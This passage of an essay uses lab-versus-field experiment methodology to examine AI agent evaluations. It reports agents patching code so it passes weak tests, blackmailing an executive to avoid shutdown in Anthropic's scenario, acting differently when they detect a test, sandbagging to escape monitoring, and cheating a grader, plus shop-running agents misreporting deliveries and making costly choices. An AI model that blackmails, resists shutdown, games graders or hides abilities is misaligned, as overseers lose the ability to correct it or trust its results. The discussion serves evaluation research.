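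An effect may shrink in the field because the setting is different, or because the laboratory estimate was too high. Laboratory estimates can easily be too high if journals prefer significant results. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 2 points everywhere, and small laboratory studies estimate it with a standard error of 2. An estimate has to reach about 3.9 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least nearly double the true effect. A large field study would find about 2 points, and readers might wrongly attribute the drop to the change of setting.

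Some published effects do not exist at all. Al-Ubaydli and List give a formula for the probability that a significant finding is true:

probability = (power × π) ÷ (power × π + α × (1 − π))

Here π is the share of the hypotheses tested that are true, power is the chance of detecting a true effect, and α is the chance of a false alarm, normally 0.05. If one hypothesis in ten is true and the power is 0.8, the probability that a significant result is true is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. If the power is only 0.2, it falls to 31 per cent. The formula assumes that researchers report their tests honestly. If they keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result, the false-alarm rate rises and the probability falls.

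The evidence suggests that laboratory effects can shrink or fail to replicate in economics as well as psychology. List reports that about two-thirds of the laboratory experiments in a large replication effort in economics replicated, with smaller effects than in the originals. A field effect that is smaller than the original laboratory effect is therefore weak evidence of a difference between settings unless someone has also repeated the laboratory experiment. For example, if the effect is 10 points in the original, 6 in an exact repeat and 4 in the field, only the 2-point difference between the repeat and the field needs to be explained by the setting.

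Publication bias can also make laboratory results seem to hold in the field more often than they do. A researcher who finds no relationship between a game and real behaviour may struggle to publish, because reviewers can always say that the two did not match closely enough. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, suspect this is one reason more studies report at least some correlation than report none.

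### The same people in both settings

Some researchers avoid differences between groups by observing the same people in both settings. At the University of Zurich, students regularly decide whether to give to two social funds. Benz and Meier invited some of them to a laboratory, gave them money and asked how much of it they would give to the same two funds. People who gave more in one setting tended to give more in the other, but the amounts differed greatly. Students who had never given to the funds gave away 75 per cent of their laboratory money according to Al-Ubaydli and List, or 60 per cent according to Levitt and List, who cite an earlier version of the study. Students who gave nothing in the two years after the experiment had given more than half of their laboratory money. Part of the gap may arise because people give more freely when an experimenter has just handed them the money.

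Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested many games and behaviours in one study. Their participants came to a laboratory on three days of the same week, for a fixed £30 plus whatever they earned. On the first day they answered 20 questions about how often they had done things such as giving money to a stranger or helping to carry someone's belongings. On the second day they played seven games that economists use to measure altruism, fairness, trust and cooperation. On the third day they did an unrelated task, and as they left they met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

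The games explained little of what people did on the way out or what they said they had done in the past. This is a more systematic test than comparing one game with one behaviour, and the result counts against using a game to find out which people are generous. But each participant met only one staged situation, and a single act is a noisy measure of character. A generous person may fail to help because they are late for a train, for example. Kessler and Vesterlund similarly say that hoping to predict all of someone's charitable giving from one measured preference is like hoping to predict their demand for every product from their demand for one.

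The finding also has little bearing on treatment effects. A game may correctly show that a matching offer makes people give more on average, even if it fails to identify the generous people. Ranking individuals perfectly would not guarantee a correct estimate of the offer's effect either.

### Code that passes the tests

Software offers one of the closest counterparts to a laboratory-field comparison for AI agents. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, an agent receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and writes a patch (a set of code changes). *UTBoost* (2025) explains that the benchmark grades each patch with two sets of automated tests. One set should fail before the repair and pass after it. The other should pass both times, to show that the patch has not broken anything else. In ordinary use, the project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and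 they also care about things the tests do not cover.

The tests can miss plain errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a fault in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to two columns of data. The test checks only the case where both columns have missing values, so a patch can pass even if it fails when only one column has them. The same study estimates that weak tests inflate agents' scores by 2.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked.

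*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a much higher error rate, from researchers who rigorously retested "plausible" fixes and found that 29.6 per cent were wrong or broke something else. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on half of its tasks would really have solved only about 35 per cent of them. The two estimates differ so much that the error rate presumably depends heavily on which agents wrote the code and how thoroughly someone checked it.

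Neither estimate measures whether maintainers would accept the patches. *Agentic Software Engineering* also reports that many patches that passed the benchmark's tests failed the wider checks projects run on every proposed change, because of their style or hidden faults. A maintainer may still reject a patch that passes all these checks because it solves the wrong problem or will be hard to maintain. The benchmark can also be too strict. Some of the original tests were so specific that they could reject correct solutions, which was one reason for creating the Verified subset.

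Benchmark scores might be too high for every agent and still rank the agents correctly, as with the four treatments in the table. But the ranking could be wrong if only some developers have trained their agents on the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, later warned that such contamination was a growing problem and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

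Researchers could measure the gap directly by asking maintainers to review patches that have passed the tests, without telling them which came from agents and which from people. The human patches would provide a baseline, because maintainers reject some human work too. If maintainers accepted 50 per cent of the agents' patches and 70 per cent of the human ones, the agents' shortfall would be 20 percentage points. The other 30 points of the agents' rejection rate would reflect how strict maintainers are with everyone.

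## Does being observed change behaviour?

Hiding from maintainers which patches came from agents would stop them from holding agents' work to a different standard, but they could still review every patch more carefully because researchers were watching. To prevent that, the researchers would have to hide the study as well. List's model represents awareness of a study as a single yes-or-no variable, but people who know about a study can change their behaviour for at least three reasons.

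### Three mechanisms

Some people care how they appear, so a borrower who knows that the librarian is keeping records may return books promptly to avoid looking careless. Others guess what the experiment is testing and act to confirm it. A borrower who gets a reminder, for example, may make a special effort because the librarian seems to hope that reminders work. People may also try harder for a while simply because someone has taken an interest in them.

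These reactions affect the results differently. Suppose that 80 per cent of reminded borrowers and 70 per cent of the others would return their books on time if they didn't know about the study. If concern for appearances raises both figures by ten points, the estimated treatment effect is still ten points. If the reminded borrowers guess the hypothesis and reach 88 per cent while the others stay at 70, the estimated effect is 18 points, nearly double the true one. If attention raises both figures for a month and then wears off, a short study overestimates both return rates but may still measure the difference between them correctly.

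Scrutiny can therefore distort an estimate of how often people behave well more than it distorts a comparison between two groups, because a shift common to both groups cancels out. Most safety tests of AI agents measure how often an agent misbehaves and have no comparison group.

Orne, who coined the term "demand characteristics", showed how far people will go to oblige an experimenter. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962) reports that when he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they tended to ask why, whereas people he had first asked to take part in an experiment tended to ask where. He also gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Orne concluded that people try to be good subjects, which includes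 working out what the study is for and helping it succeed.

### Anonymity and generosity

The dictator game is well suited to testing whether people care about appearances, because a player who gives money away gains nothing from it except looking generous. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues arranged the game so that not even the experimenter could learn who had given what. Players privately took dollar bills from envelopes that also held blank slips of paper, so nobody could tell from an envelope's thickness how much money was left. Levitt and List report that 22 of 48 players (46 per cent) gave at least $3 of their $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 (16 per cent) did so under full anonymity.

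*Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, 2002) suggests that anonymity is only part of the explanation. Fewer than a fifth of players kept everything when the experimenters gave them the money. Between 70 and 80 per cent did so when they had earned it, and more than 95 per cent when they had earned it and were anonymous. Most of the change came from earning the money, although anonymity might have seemed more important if the researchers had introduced it first.

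Other laboratories have found no sign of an effect from anonymity. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) tested for it in dictator games, and Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) in dictator games and two others. The elaborate envelopes may themselves have been a cue. A player who sees an experimenter take such trouble over secrecy could reasonably conclude that the experimenter expects people to keep the money.

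List (2007) produced a similar fall in generosity without changing anonymity. About 71 per cent of his players gave something in a standard dictator game, but only about 35 per cent did when the rules also let them take a dollar from the other player. In the standard game, players can only give money away, which is a strong hint about what the experiment is for. If they gave because they like to give, adding an option they don't use should make little difference.

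Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, tested whether people give when they don't know they are being studied. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man who claimed to be hurrying to the airport gave strangers his leftover casino chips while another person stood nearby. None of the strangers who were unaware of the experiment shared the chips with that person, even when the man mentioned that they could. Those who were told it was an experiment gave about as much as people do in laboratories.

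That result comes from a single situation, in which offering casino chips to someone at a bus stop might itself seem strange. Jan Stoop (2014) ran another natural field experiment in the Netherlands, with cash in envelopes, and found that people were about equally generous whether or not they knew about the study. The share of giving that awareness explains can therefore range from all to none, depending on the setting.

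### Eyes, lights and doctors

Some experiments have tested whether a picture of eyes changes behaviour, as it might if concern for appearances were automatic. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put a picture above an honesty box in a university coffee room, and people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when it showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. Many similar experiments followed, and *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) combined them. It found no evidence that eyes increase the amount people give, across 26 experiments, or the chance that they give anything, across 27. A later meta-analysis by Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) did find that eyes reduced antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft, but it covered fewer experiments. A picture of eyes is also a much weaker treatment than a researcher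 with a clipboard, so the null results on generosity are weak evidence about the effect of real observers.

The best-known example of a reaction to attention comes from the Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting in the 1920s. According to textbooks, output rose after every change, even when the lights were dimmed, because the workers responded to the researchers' interest. Levitt and List reanalysed the original data, which many people had thought lost, in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011) and did not find this pattern. The researchers had usually changed the lights on Sundays, and output was higher on Mondays than on Saturdays whether or not the lights had changed. Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect, since output responded more to changes in artificial light, which the experimenters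 controlled, than to changes in daylight.

Clinics in Tanzania provide better evidence. In *Outpatient Process Quality Evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) asked patients which questions the clinician had asked and which examinations had followed. Because this information came from patients, the researchers could compare visits before and after an observer entered the room. Quality jumped when the observer arrived, then fell back to its earlier level within roughly 10 to 15 consultations. In later work, Leonard and Masatu used the jump to measure the gap between what clinicians can do and what they usually do. An observed consultation was a reasonable guide to a clinician's ability, but it overstated the quality of care that patients normally received.

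### How strong are demand effects?

Researchers can rarely tell how much their subjects have guessed about what is expected of them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, avoid this problem by telling one group that the researchers expect people who get these instructions to give more than usual, and another group that they expect people to give less. If subjects' own guesses are no stronger than these hints, and people don't deliberately defy the hints, behaviour without any demand effect must lie between that of the two groups.

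Across 11 standard tasks, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. That is about 4 cents in a game where gifts average 40 cents with a standard deviation of 30 cents. When the researchers instead told subjects that giving more or less would do them a favour, the difference grew to about 0.6 standard deviations, or 18 cents in the same game.

The range is wider for a treatment effect, because subjects in the two groups may guess in opposite directions. If demand could move each group's average anywhere within a 4-cent range, it could move the difference between the groups anywhere within an 8-cent range. An 8-cent range matters little if the estimated effect is 20 cents, but it could account for an effect of 5 cents.

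De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects are probably modest in typical experiments. But their subjects took part online, for small sums, and had little reason to please strangers. Orne's subjects faced a scientist in person and may well have been more eager to please.

### What AI models recognise

An AI model can react to a test only if something reveals that it is a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models to tell them apart. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents it scored 0.95, close to the 0.996 that two human reviewers scored. The models also mistook real use for tests too often.

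Those models are now old, and later ones seem more suspicious. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in autumn 2026, say they suspect a test more often than any of its other recent models. Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these signs appeared to influence something the model did in 43 per cent of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the suspicion made Mythos behave.

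Recognising a test is also different from knowing what the test rewards. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model can reason this way without deciding whether it is being tested, and its reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it must follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones, to pass.

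Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced this reasoning through part of the training of OpenAI's o3. During training meant to improve its abilities, the share of safety tests in which o3 mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no safety tasks. They suggest that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model score well on many kinds of task, so training may encourage it. Orne's subjects looked for the purpose of the experiment because they wanted to be helpful, whereas models may do so because training has rewarded it, but the effect on results could be much the same.

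### Worse in the test than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in a test than in use. They studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide whether to respect it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that they compared a safety test about respecting warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect models to behave better in tests than in use, as the Tanzanian clinicians did.

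The models did suspect the test. Depending on the model, they mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning for 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but for only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of production cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent, but it rose to 61.3 per cent when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings and fell to 22.8 per cent when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection.

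The success rate was probably low because agents mistook a note telling them not to touch a folder for a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page or a file. A well-behaved agent should ignore prompt injections, so ignoring the note and carrying on would have been correct in a test of prompt injection.

These percentages alone do not show that the guesses caused the behaviour, because the cases where models guessed correctly may also have had clearer warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the correct objective and fell substantially when it was told the wrong one.

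This resembles a demand effect much more than good conduct under observation. If models behaved well whenever they thought someone was watching, telling them about the evaluation should have improved their conduct, whatever the evaluation's objective. Instead, their behaviour followed what they believed the test was measuring. In a similarly designed experiment, de Quidt and colleagues also told subjects what the researchers were looking for and moved behaviour in both directions.

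Telling people that researchers expect larger gifts is only a hint, but telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to instructing it to respect them. This difference weakens the parallel between the two cases. Models follow instructions readily, so the intervention may measure how strongly they respond to a plain statement, and exaggerate the effect of a model's own unstated guess about what is being tested.

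### How far the comparison can be trusted

The gap between test and production behaviour is less certain than the result of the experiment on objectives. Test cases only approximately match production cases, as Infobae notes, and the two may differ in ways unrelated to suspicion. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes its fixed safety tests as environments designed to bring out known misbehaviour. Warnings in such a test may be harder to interpret, or more inconvenient to obey, than those that users of a coding agent normally run into. If so, models would do worse in the test even if they never suspected they were being tested.

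Wrong guesses may explain only part of the gap, and differences between the cases could matter too. Suppose that the six gaps averaged about 24 points, near the middle of their range, and that the overall success rate of 46.1 per cent applies to the same cases. Production success would then be about 70 per cent. Even when models guessed correctly, they succeeded in only 61.3 per cent of test cases, so something else would have to explain the remaining 9 points or so. This is only an illustration, because the average gap may have been quite different.

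The results also come from only six models, all from one company. OpenAI describes these models as having high rates of metagaming, so other models might show a smaller gap or none. Suspicion was also far more common in these production cases than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's earlier metagaming study confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The two studies used different measures and probably different models, and an agent that has just met a warning has more reason to suspect a test than one fixing a typo. But the difference is so large that neither figure can serve as a general rate.

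Even so, OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the test tended to behave better in production. The test may therefore be useful for comparing models even though it gives the wrong rate for each. But the comparison included only six models, and adding another could easily change the order.

### When suspicion improves conduct

Other experiments do find that models behave better when they suspect a test. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues. In its scenario, a model runs a company's email and reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair to prevent the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only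 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was a test.

This is a large difference, but nobody randomised whether the model concluded that it was being tested. In some runs the model might already have been inclined towards caution, which could have made it both more suspicious and better behaved. The scenario also has strong demand characteristics, since it gives the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, and little else to do. But if the model had merely been playing the part that the story seemed to call for, recognising the story as a test should not have made blackmail so much rarer.

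In July 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that directly manipulated a model's suspicion. The company had developed a technique for reading which concepts are active inside a model before it writes anything. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in the scenario, but concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers switched these concepts off and reran the scenario, the model threatened blackmail "some of the time".

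Anthropic concluded that knowledge of the test may partly explain the original good behaviour. That seems fair, although "some of the time" could mean 2 per cent of runs or 40. Switching off the concept "fictional" may also remove other things besides suspicion of a test, such as a general readiness to doubt the emails' claims. Switching off an equal number of unrelated concepts would show whether the disturbance alone causes blackmail.

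OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had found an effect in the same direction in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, became more common when the researchers removed mentions of a test and less common when they added them.

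Both sets of results could arise because models act on what they think the test rewards. If so, whether recognising a test improves behaviour depends on how easy the objective is to guess. In the blackmail scenario, a model that recognises the test can easily guess the objective, because no plausible examiner would reward blackmail, so it behaves better. In the test about warnings, a model can recognise the test and still mistake its purpose, so suspicion may not improve its behaviour and may even make it worse.

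An experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, also fits this account. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, they could get it to do the things it had refused to do. The model behaved worse with a grader present, whereas someone who cares about appearances should behave better. Presumably its training had taught it to do whatever a grader might reward.

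Models may also have a reason to fail a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible for a model to hide a dangerous ability to improve its chances of deployment or avoid closer monitoring. A low score would then be falsely reassuring. The model's behaviour would depend on its guess about the consequences of a score, as well as its guess about the objective.

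### Experiments that could separate the explanations

No published result rules out the possibility that some models behave well because someone may be watching while others try to satisfy a grader. The two explanations do predict different results if researchers randomise what an agent knows while keeping the task the same:

| Change to the task | If agents behave well under observation | If agents act on a guess about the objective |
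|---|---|---|
| Say only that it is a test | Conduct improves | Little change, unless the objective is obvious |
| Say that it is a test and name a wrong objective | Conduct still improves | Conduct gets worse |
| Say that a person will read the log but nobody will score it | Conduct improves | Little change |
| Switch off internal signs of a test when the agent has mistaken its objective | Conduct gets worse | Conduct improves |

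Hsu and Arnesen have tried something close to the first two, and their results favour the second explanation, at least for the models and test they used. The last one would apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI's test about warnings. The same models should also go through the blackmail scenario, because the existing studies used different models and different tests, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

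These experiments are practical in a sandbox. With 400 runs in each condition and success rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 3.5 percentage points, so researchers would usually detect a true difference of 10 points. They would also need to vary the tasks, because 400 runs of one task could yield a precise estimate that applies only to a single unusual warning.

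To find out whether suspicion causes the gap between tests and production, researchers could start with real cases and add signs of a test one at a time, such as an implausible file date or an obviously invented company name. OpenAI already replays real conversations, partly because models recognise ordinary tests, but it warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial. If the warnings stayed the same and agents ignored more of them as these signs accumulated, differences in difficulty could not be the cause.

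Researchers should also not rely entirely on what a model writes about its suspicions. One test in OpenAI's metagaming study gave o3 a reason to falsify records. Between the end of capability training and the released model, written metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

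## Do real stakes change behaviour?

An agent in a sandbox cannot lose anybody's money, so the test differs from ordinary use even if the agent doesn't suspect it is being tested. Levitt and List listed the size of the stakes among the factors that can make laboratory behaviour a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether the stakes need to be real in experiments with human subjects.

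### Why economists pay their subjects

Vernon Smith explained why economists pay their subjects in *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976). To test a theory of markets, a researcher needs to know what the goods are worth to each trader, which is hard to discover with real goods. Smith's solution was to have people trade tokens and promise each buyer a fixed sum for every token. A buyer who can redeem a token for $10 and pays $7 for it keeps $3. As long as she prefers more money to less, the researcher knows that the token is worth $10 to her. Her earnings must also depend on her choices, and the money must outweigh other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please.

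Many psychologists pay a flat fee or give course credit instead. They often study how people judge or remember things, and assume that most people try reasonably hard anyway. Small payments can also worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students 50 questions from an aptitude test. Unpaid students answered about 28 correctly, those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23, and those who earned a whole shekel got about 35.

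Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied payment. Higher pay usually left average performance unchanged, though it tended to make results less variable. It helped in tasks where effort improves the answer, and it made people less generous and less willing to take risks. No replicated study had eliminated people's departures from rational choice just by paying more. Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi very large sums for avoiding four well-known errors of reasoning. The students took 40 per cent longer to answer but did little or no better.

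### Which human choices respond to money

Holt and Laury (2002) asked people to make ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. People chose it about five times on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them for real, the average number of safer choices rose to 6.0, and at 90 times the original prizes it rose to 7.2. Large hypothetical prizes had no such effect. The large real prizes always came after the hypothetical ones, and Harrison and colleagues (2005) showed that this order exaggerated the result. Holt and Laury then repeated the experiment without the order problem, and people still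 became more cautious as the real prizes grew.

Hypothetical bias is people's tendency to say they would pay more for something than they actually do. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average. Murphy and colleagues (2005) included only studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and real willingness to pay. The average ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. A few extreme results can produce such a difference.

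In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Cameron (1999) ran the game in Indonesia with sums of up to three times what participants typically spent in a month. Proposers offered about the same share as they did with smaller sums, but responders were more willing to accept a given share. Andersen and colleagues (2011) used sums of up to 20,000 rupees in north-east India, about 1,600 hours' pay, and worded the instructions to encourage low offers. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer. Rejecting a fifth of the sum costs a responder $2 when the sum is $10 and $200 when it is $1,000, though the insult is presumably no worse.

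Choices about waiting seem to depend much less on payment. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023) asked 2,043 people in Spain, Nigeria and the UK to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They paid some participants for certain, gave others a one-in-ten chance of payment and asked the rest to imagine the money. The three methods gave mostly the same results.

Real money seems to matter most when people answering a hypothetical question can seem generous, brave or principled without giving anything up, or when more effort would improve the answer. It matters less when people lack the necessary skill or have no reason to flatter themselves. This pattern fits the studies above, but it is an explanation after the fact, and it could easily fail on a new task.

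### What does an agent have to lose?

Smith's method works because people want money. An agent can manage a bank balance, but it doesn't need the money, and the account's owner bears any loss. The agent's motivation comes instead from an instruction such as "make a profit", together with training that rewarded the model for completing tasks. An experimenter can therefore induce a value in an agent with a written instruction, whether the money is real or simulated.

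The induced value may still not outweigh other motives. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic told an agent running an office shop to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it still handed out discounts. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, giving it more money to lose might not have helped.

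Real money can affect an agent's results in at least four ways:

- The model may act differently if it believes that real people will bear the consequences.
- Real sales and losses give it different feedback from simulated ones.
- Customers and suppliers behave differently when they can gain or lose something.
- Experimenters take more care when a mistake costs them money.

### Changing only what the model is told

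Researchers can study belief alone by changing what a prompt says about the payoffs. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, played short games in which each point was supposedly worth either $50 or $5,000. In six versions of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it returned the other player's cooperation 96 per cent of the time at the lower stake and 97 per cent at the higher one. The stake mattered more in one trust game, where it repaid trust 66 per cent of the time at the lower stake and 92 per cent at the higher one. The rise is surprising, because a larger stake makes it more tempting to keep the money. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found that the size of the payoffs affects cooperation.

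*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. For each comparison, a model wrote the same piece twice, from prompts that differed only in what success would bring about, such as saving a number of lives in one country or in another. Judges who did not know about these outcomes then compared the two pieces. The models did not write better for the outcomes they preferred. They may not have believed the outcomes were real, or they may already have been writing as well as they could. A person can usually try harder, but it is less clear whether a model can when it writes a short essay.

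A model might also respond to an offer of money by imitating a paid human. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) instructed models to act as human decision makers and multiplied the stakes by up to 1,000, so any change in their choices could be imitation. *Artificial Effort* (2026) used a better design for detecting imitation because it varied the offer of pay for each correct answer separately from the request to simulate a human.

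More realistic prompts bring a different problem, because the added detail changes the task. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) replaced abstract gambles with decisions such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop or a traditional one, and explained who would bear the consequences. The paper acknowledges that this changed the task. For example, a sensible adviser might take a risk with points that they wouldn't take with a farmer's harvest, even if both were imaginary.

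### A vending business, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business and then, with Anthropic, a real one. In the simulation, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It emails wholesalers, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy. For example, if a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and each 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent, then charging $2.40 (20 per cent more) cuts sales by 30 per cent to seven cans, before adjustments for the weather, the day, the variety of stock and chance.

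Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task for five hours. But these figures include unsold stock, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with. In its shortest run, Claude treated deliveries as having arrived when they had not, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when a $2 fee kept coming out of its account.

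The real shop, a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office, differed in much more than its money:

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff, who could chat with the agent |
| Wholesalers | Emails written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, without the agent's knowledge |
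| Length | Up to 2,000 messages, usually 5 to 10 hours of computing | About a month |
| Repetition | Five runs per model | One shop |

The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers for a time to pay into an account that did not exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It once claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Agents became confused about their situation in both the simulation and the real shop, so the simulation did predict that kind of failure.

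The simulation could not have revealed the discounts, because its customers had no way to ask for one. In the real shop, Anthropic's staff haggled and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. The difference probably has more to do with conversation than with money, since the same staff could presumably have talked the agent out of play money too. The real shop was also partly staged. For example, its email tool could not send real emails, so an agent that suspected it was in a simulation would have been partly right.

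Experimenters' precautions also affected the results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines that the company had installed by that month, with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion. In another case, a human reviewer stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer with an imaginary budget. These precautions were sensible, but real losses may understate what an unsupervised agent would lose as a result. In a simulation, an agent can go bankrupt without anyone stepping in. Kapoor and colleagues add that accounts of open-world evaluations often come only from the people who ran them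 and receive little independent checking.

### Later shops and simulations

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Anthropic had switched to newer models, added better tools and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had also appointed a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. One change, showing the agent what it had paid for each item, gave it better feedback without changing the stakes.

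Different customers could still ruin the business. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both the old and new versions. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the newsroom's machine started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. The shop opened with two human employees, a budget of $100,000 and rent of $7,500 a month (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*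 (2026) relays a report that it was still losing money in September. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

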